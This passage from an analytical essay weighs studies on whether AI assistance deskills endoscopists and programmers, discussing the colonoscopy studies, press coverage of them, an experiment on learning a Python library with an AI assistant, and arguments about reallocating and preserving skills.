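Mori also took part in the most direct follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

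| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the tool. For the experienced doctors, who are the fair comparison with the Polish ones, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but just includes a fall of about five percentage points, to 23%. The gap between the two estimates is also weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks, because a gap this wide would occur about 7% of the time if the true effect were the same in both countries.

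The gain that the less experienced group appeared to keep came mostly from a change in how many colonoscopies each doctor did. Three doctors with below-average detection rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so doctors with higher detection rates made up more of the total. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03, or no real change.

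Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any reliance the Norwegians had developed could have worn off. The Norwegian study may also have missed a loss because its measure excludes growths under 5 mm. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so any growths they had begun to miss were probably small. The tool also did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may have had little reason to depend on it.

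A Japanese study tests the idea of a temporary effect, because its doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years and analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined without the tool. Detection in the unassisted procedures did not decline, and doctors who were good at detecting adenomas at the start kept improving. Alternating between working with and without AI therefore doesn't always make doctors worse without it.

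However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve with ordinary experience, which could hide a modest loss of skill. The researchers had also matched the two groups of patients on their recorded characteristics, yet doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the tool and only 16 with it. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between patients. It adds that studies of deskilling vary too much in period, population and method to allow a firm conclusion. If such a gap can remain after matching several thousand patients in one hospital, a difference between autumn and winter patients could well have contributed to the Polish result.

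### From a detection rate to a headline

The newspaper account was much firmer. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025) presented a fall of six percentage points as a relative fall. The arithmetic is right, since 6.0 is 21% of 28.4. But the headline presents a difference between two groups of patients as a decline in the doctors' ability, and it omits the confidence interval for that relative fall, which runs from roughly 6% to 37%.

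The headline of the Czech article *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, on Centrum.cz, says that doctors with AI overlooked 22% of tumour lesions that they had previously found without trouble. In fact, doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 22% of patients, and nobody examined the patients a second time to count what the doctors had missed. The text of the article is more careful, and explains that the study does not claim permanent damage.

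Headlines of this kind continued after the Norwegian results appeared in June 2026. A month later, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) ran with a summary line stating that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". The article also cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. Those worries deserve attention, but like airline pilots' opinions of their own flying, they don't measure skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found one study, the Polish one.

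### Programmers who never learned the library

The claim about software engineers rests on a different kind of study, a randomised experiment on people learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 professional programmers a Python task using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex. Half could ask an AI chat assistant for help, and the other half had only documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz about the library.

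The programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research was done. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code goes wrong. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Random assignment makes this a much better test of cause than the colonoscopy study. Workload or a change of patients can't explain the gap, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.01). The estimated gap is 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

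The result also varied with how people used the assistant. According to the paper's abstract, those who handed over the whole task gained some speed but learned less. Those who asked follow-up questions or wanted the code explained did better on the quiz. However, Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these ways of working. A programmer who is curious about how a library works may both ask more questions and learn more, with or without AI. An employer who ordered everyone to ask for explanations might therefore see less improvement than the comparison suggests.

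The experiment shows that people learned less from one short task when they used AI. It did not measure skill decay, because the participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose. It also did not test how much they would learn over a year of working with the library, when errors in the AI's code would give them reasons to study it.

Sean Goedecke, a software blogger, complained in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes you "slower and dumber". The data contradict "slower", since the AI group was if anything faster. The quiz covered only one library, so it can't show that AI makes people less intelligent.

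Goedecke says the experiment is structured like *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 MIT study in which people wrote essays with or without AI while researchers recorded their brain activity. A recording made during a task can show that people are doing less of the work themselves, but not that they have become less able to do it.

Learning with AI doesn't always leave people worse off. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that trainee endoscopists who had trained with the tool did better once they worked independently than those who had trained conventionally. They studied only six people and did not assign them at random, so this is slight evidence. But AI might plausibly affect trainee endoscopists and programmers differently, because a box on the screen shows a trainee what a growth looks like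 and leaves the rest of the examination to her, whereas an assistant that writes the code may leave a programmer with nothing to work out.

### When it makes sense to let a skill go

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asked "so what?" about the Polish result. He says in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* ("Is AI making doctors worse?") that new technology often makes old skills obsolete without harm. Few doctors today could examine a heart and lungs the way doctors did before the stethoscope, and patients don't suffer for it.

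Van de Sande and colleagues developed this idea, arguing that if a tool reliably spots growths, endoscopists may spend less time studying every frame and more time exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading. Their argument resembles Moray's defence of looking away from a reliable machine, but concerns practice rather than attention.

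Whether an AI tool is worth the loss of skill depends on how often it is available and how much it helps. If the Polish fall reflects a real loss of skill, doctors who use AI find adenomas in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4% before. If the tool adds eight percentage points to the old rate, they find adenomas in about 36.5% of patients when it is on. Their overall rate is then higher than before if the tool is on for more than about 43% of colonoscopies. A hospital where it works on 98% of days would gain far more than it lost.

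Budzyń and colleagues suspect, however, that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them may already have become worse at working alone. If the eight points are added to 22.4%, the assisted rate is only about 30.5%, and the tool must be used in about three quarters of colonoscopies to break even. In the Polish centres, the assisted rate was 25.3%, and at that level even using the tool in every colonoscopy would not make up for the loss. Van de Sande and colleagues wrote that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening, but nobody measured whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

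The total also counts all adenomas equally. Many of the extra growths that doctors find with AI are tiny. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the tools reduce cancer or deaths from it. This makes both the benefit of the tool and the harm from losing a little unassisted skill less certain.

Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial accompanying the Polish study, replied to Wachter that AI differs from a stethoscope because people have to keep supervising it. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and someone has to notice if it performs worse as patients and equipment change. In colonoscopy, an endoscopist must also reject the boxes the tool draws around harmless folds and find the growths it misses, and finding those takes the skill the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

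Programmers face the same difficulty, so Shen and Tamkin focused their quiz on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which they considered the skills people need to oversee AI-written code. Losing the ability to write a routine from memory matters little if a programmer can still tell when the routine is wrong.

The reply is persuasive about the need for judgement, but it doesn't establish that everyone must keep practising the whole task by hand. An editor can recognise a bad novel without being able to write a good one. Programmers can also run tests on code they could not have written, or use a second AI system to look for faults. Shen and Tamkin tested what people understood on their own, and did not have them check faulty AI code with the tools a real team would have. An experiment that did so would show whether programmers who score 50% instead of 67% let more errors through.

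Meanwhile, hospitals can try to protect the skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The records would be useful for a department but slow to reveal a problem with one doctor. A hospital would need about 800 of that doctor's unassisted colonoscopies from before the tool was introduced, and another 800 from after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 Polish endoscopists together did fewer than 800 without AI in the three months after it was introduced.
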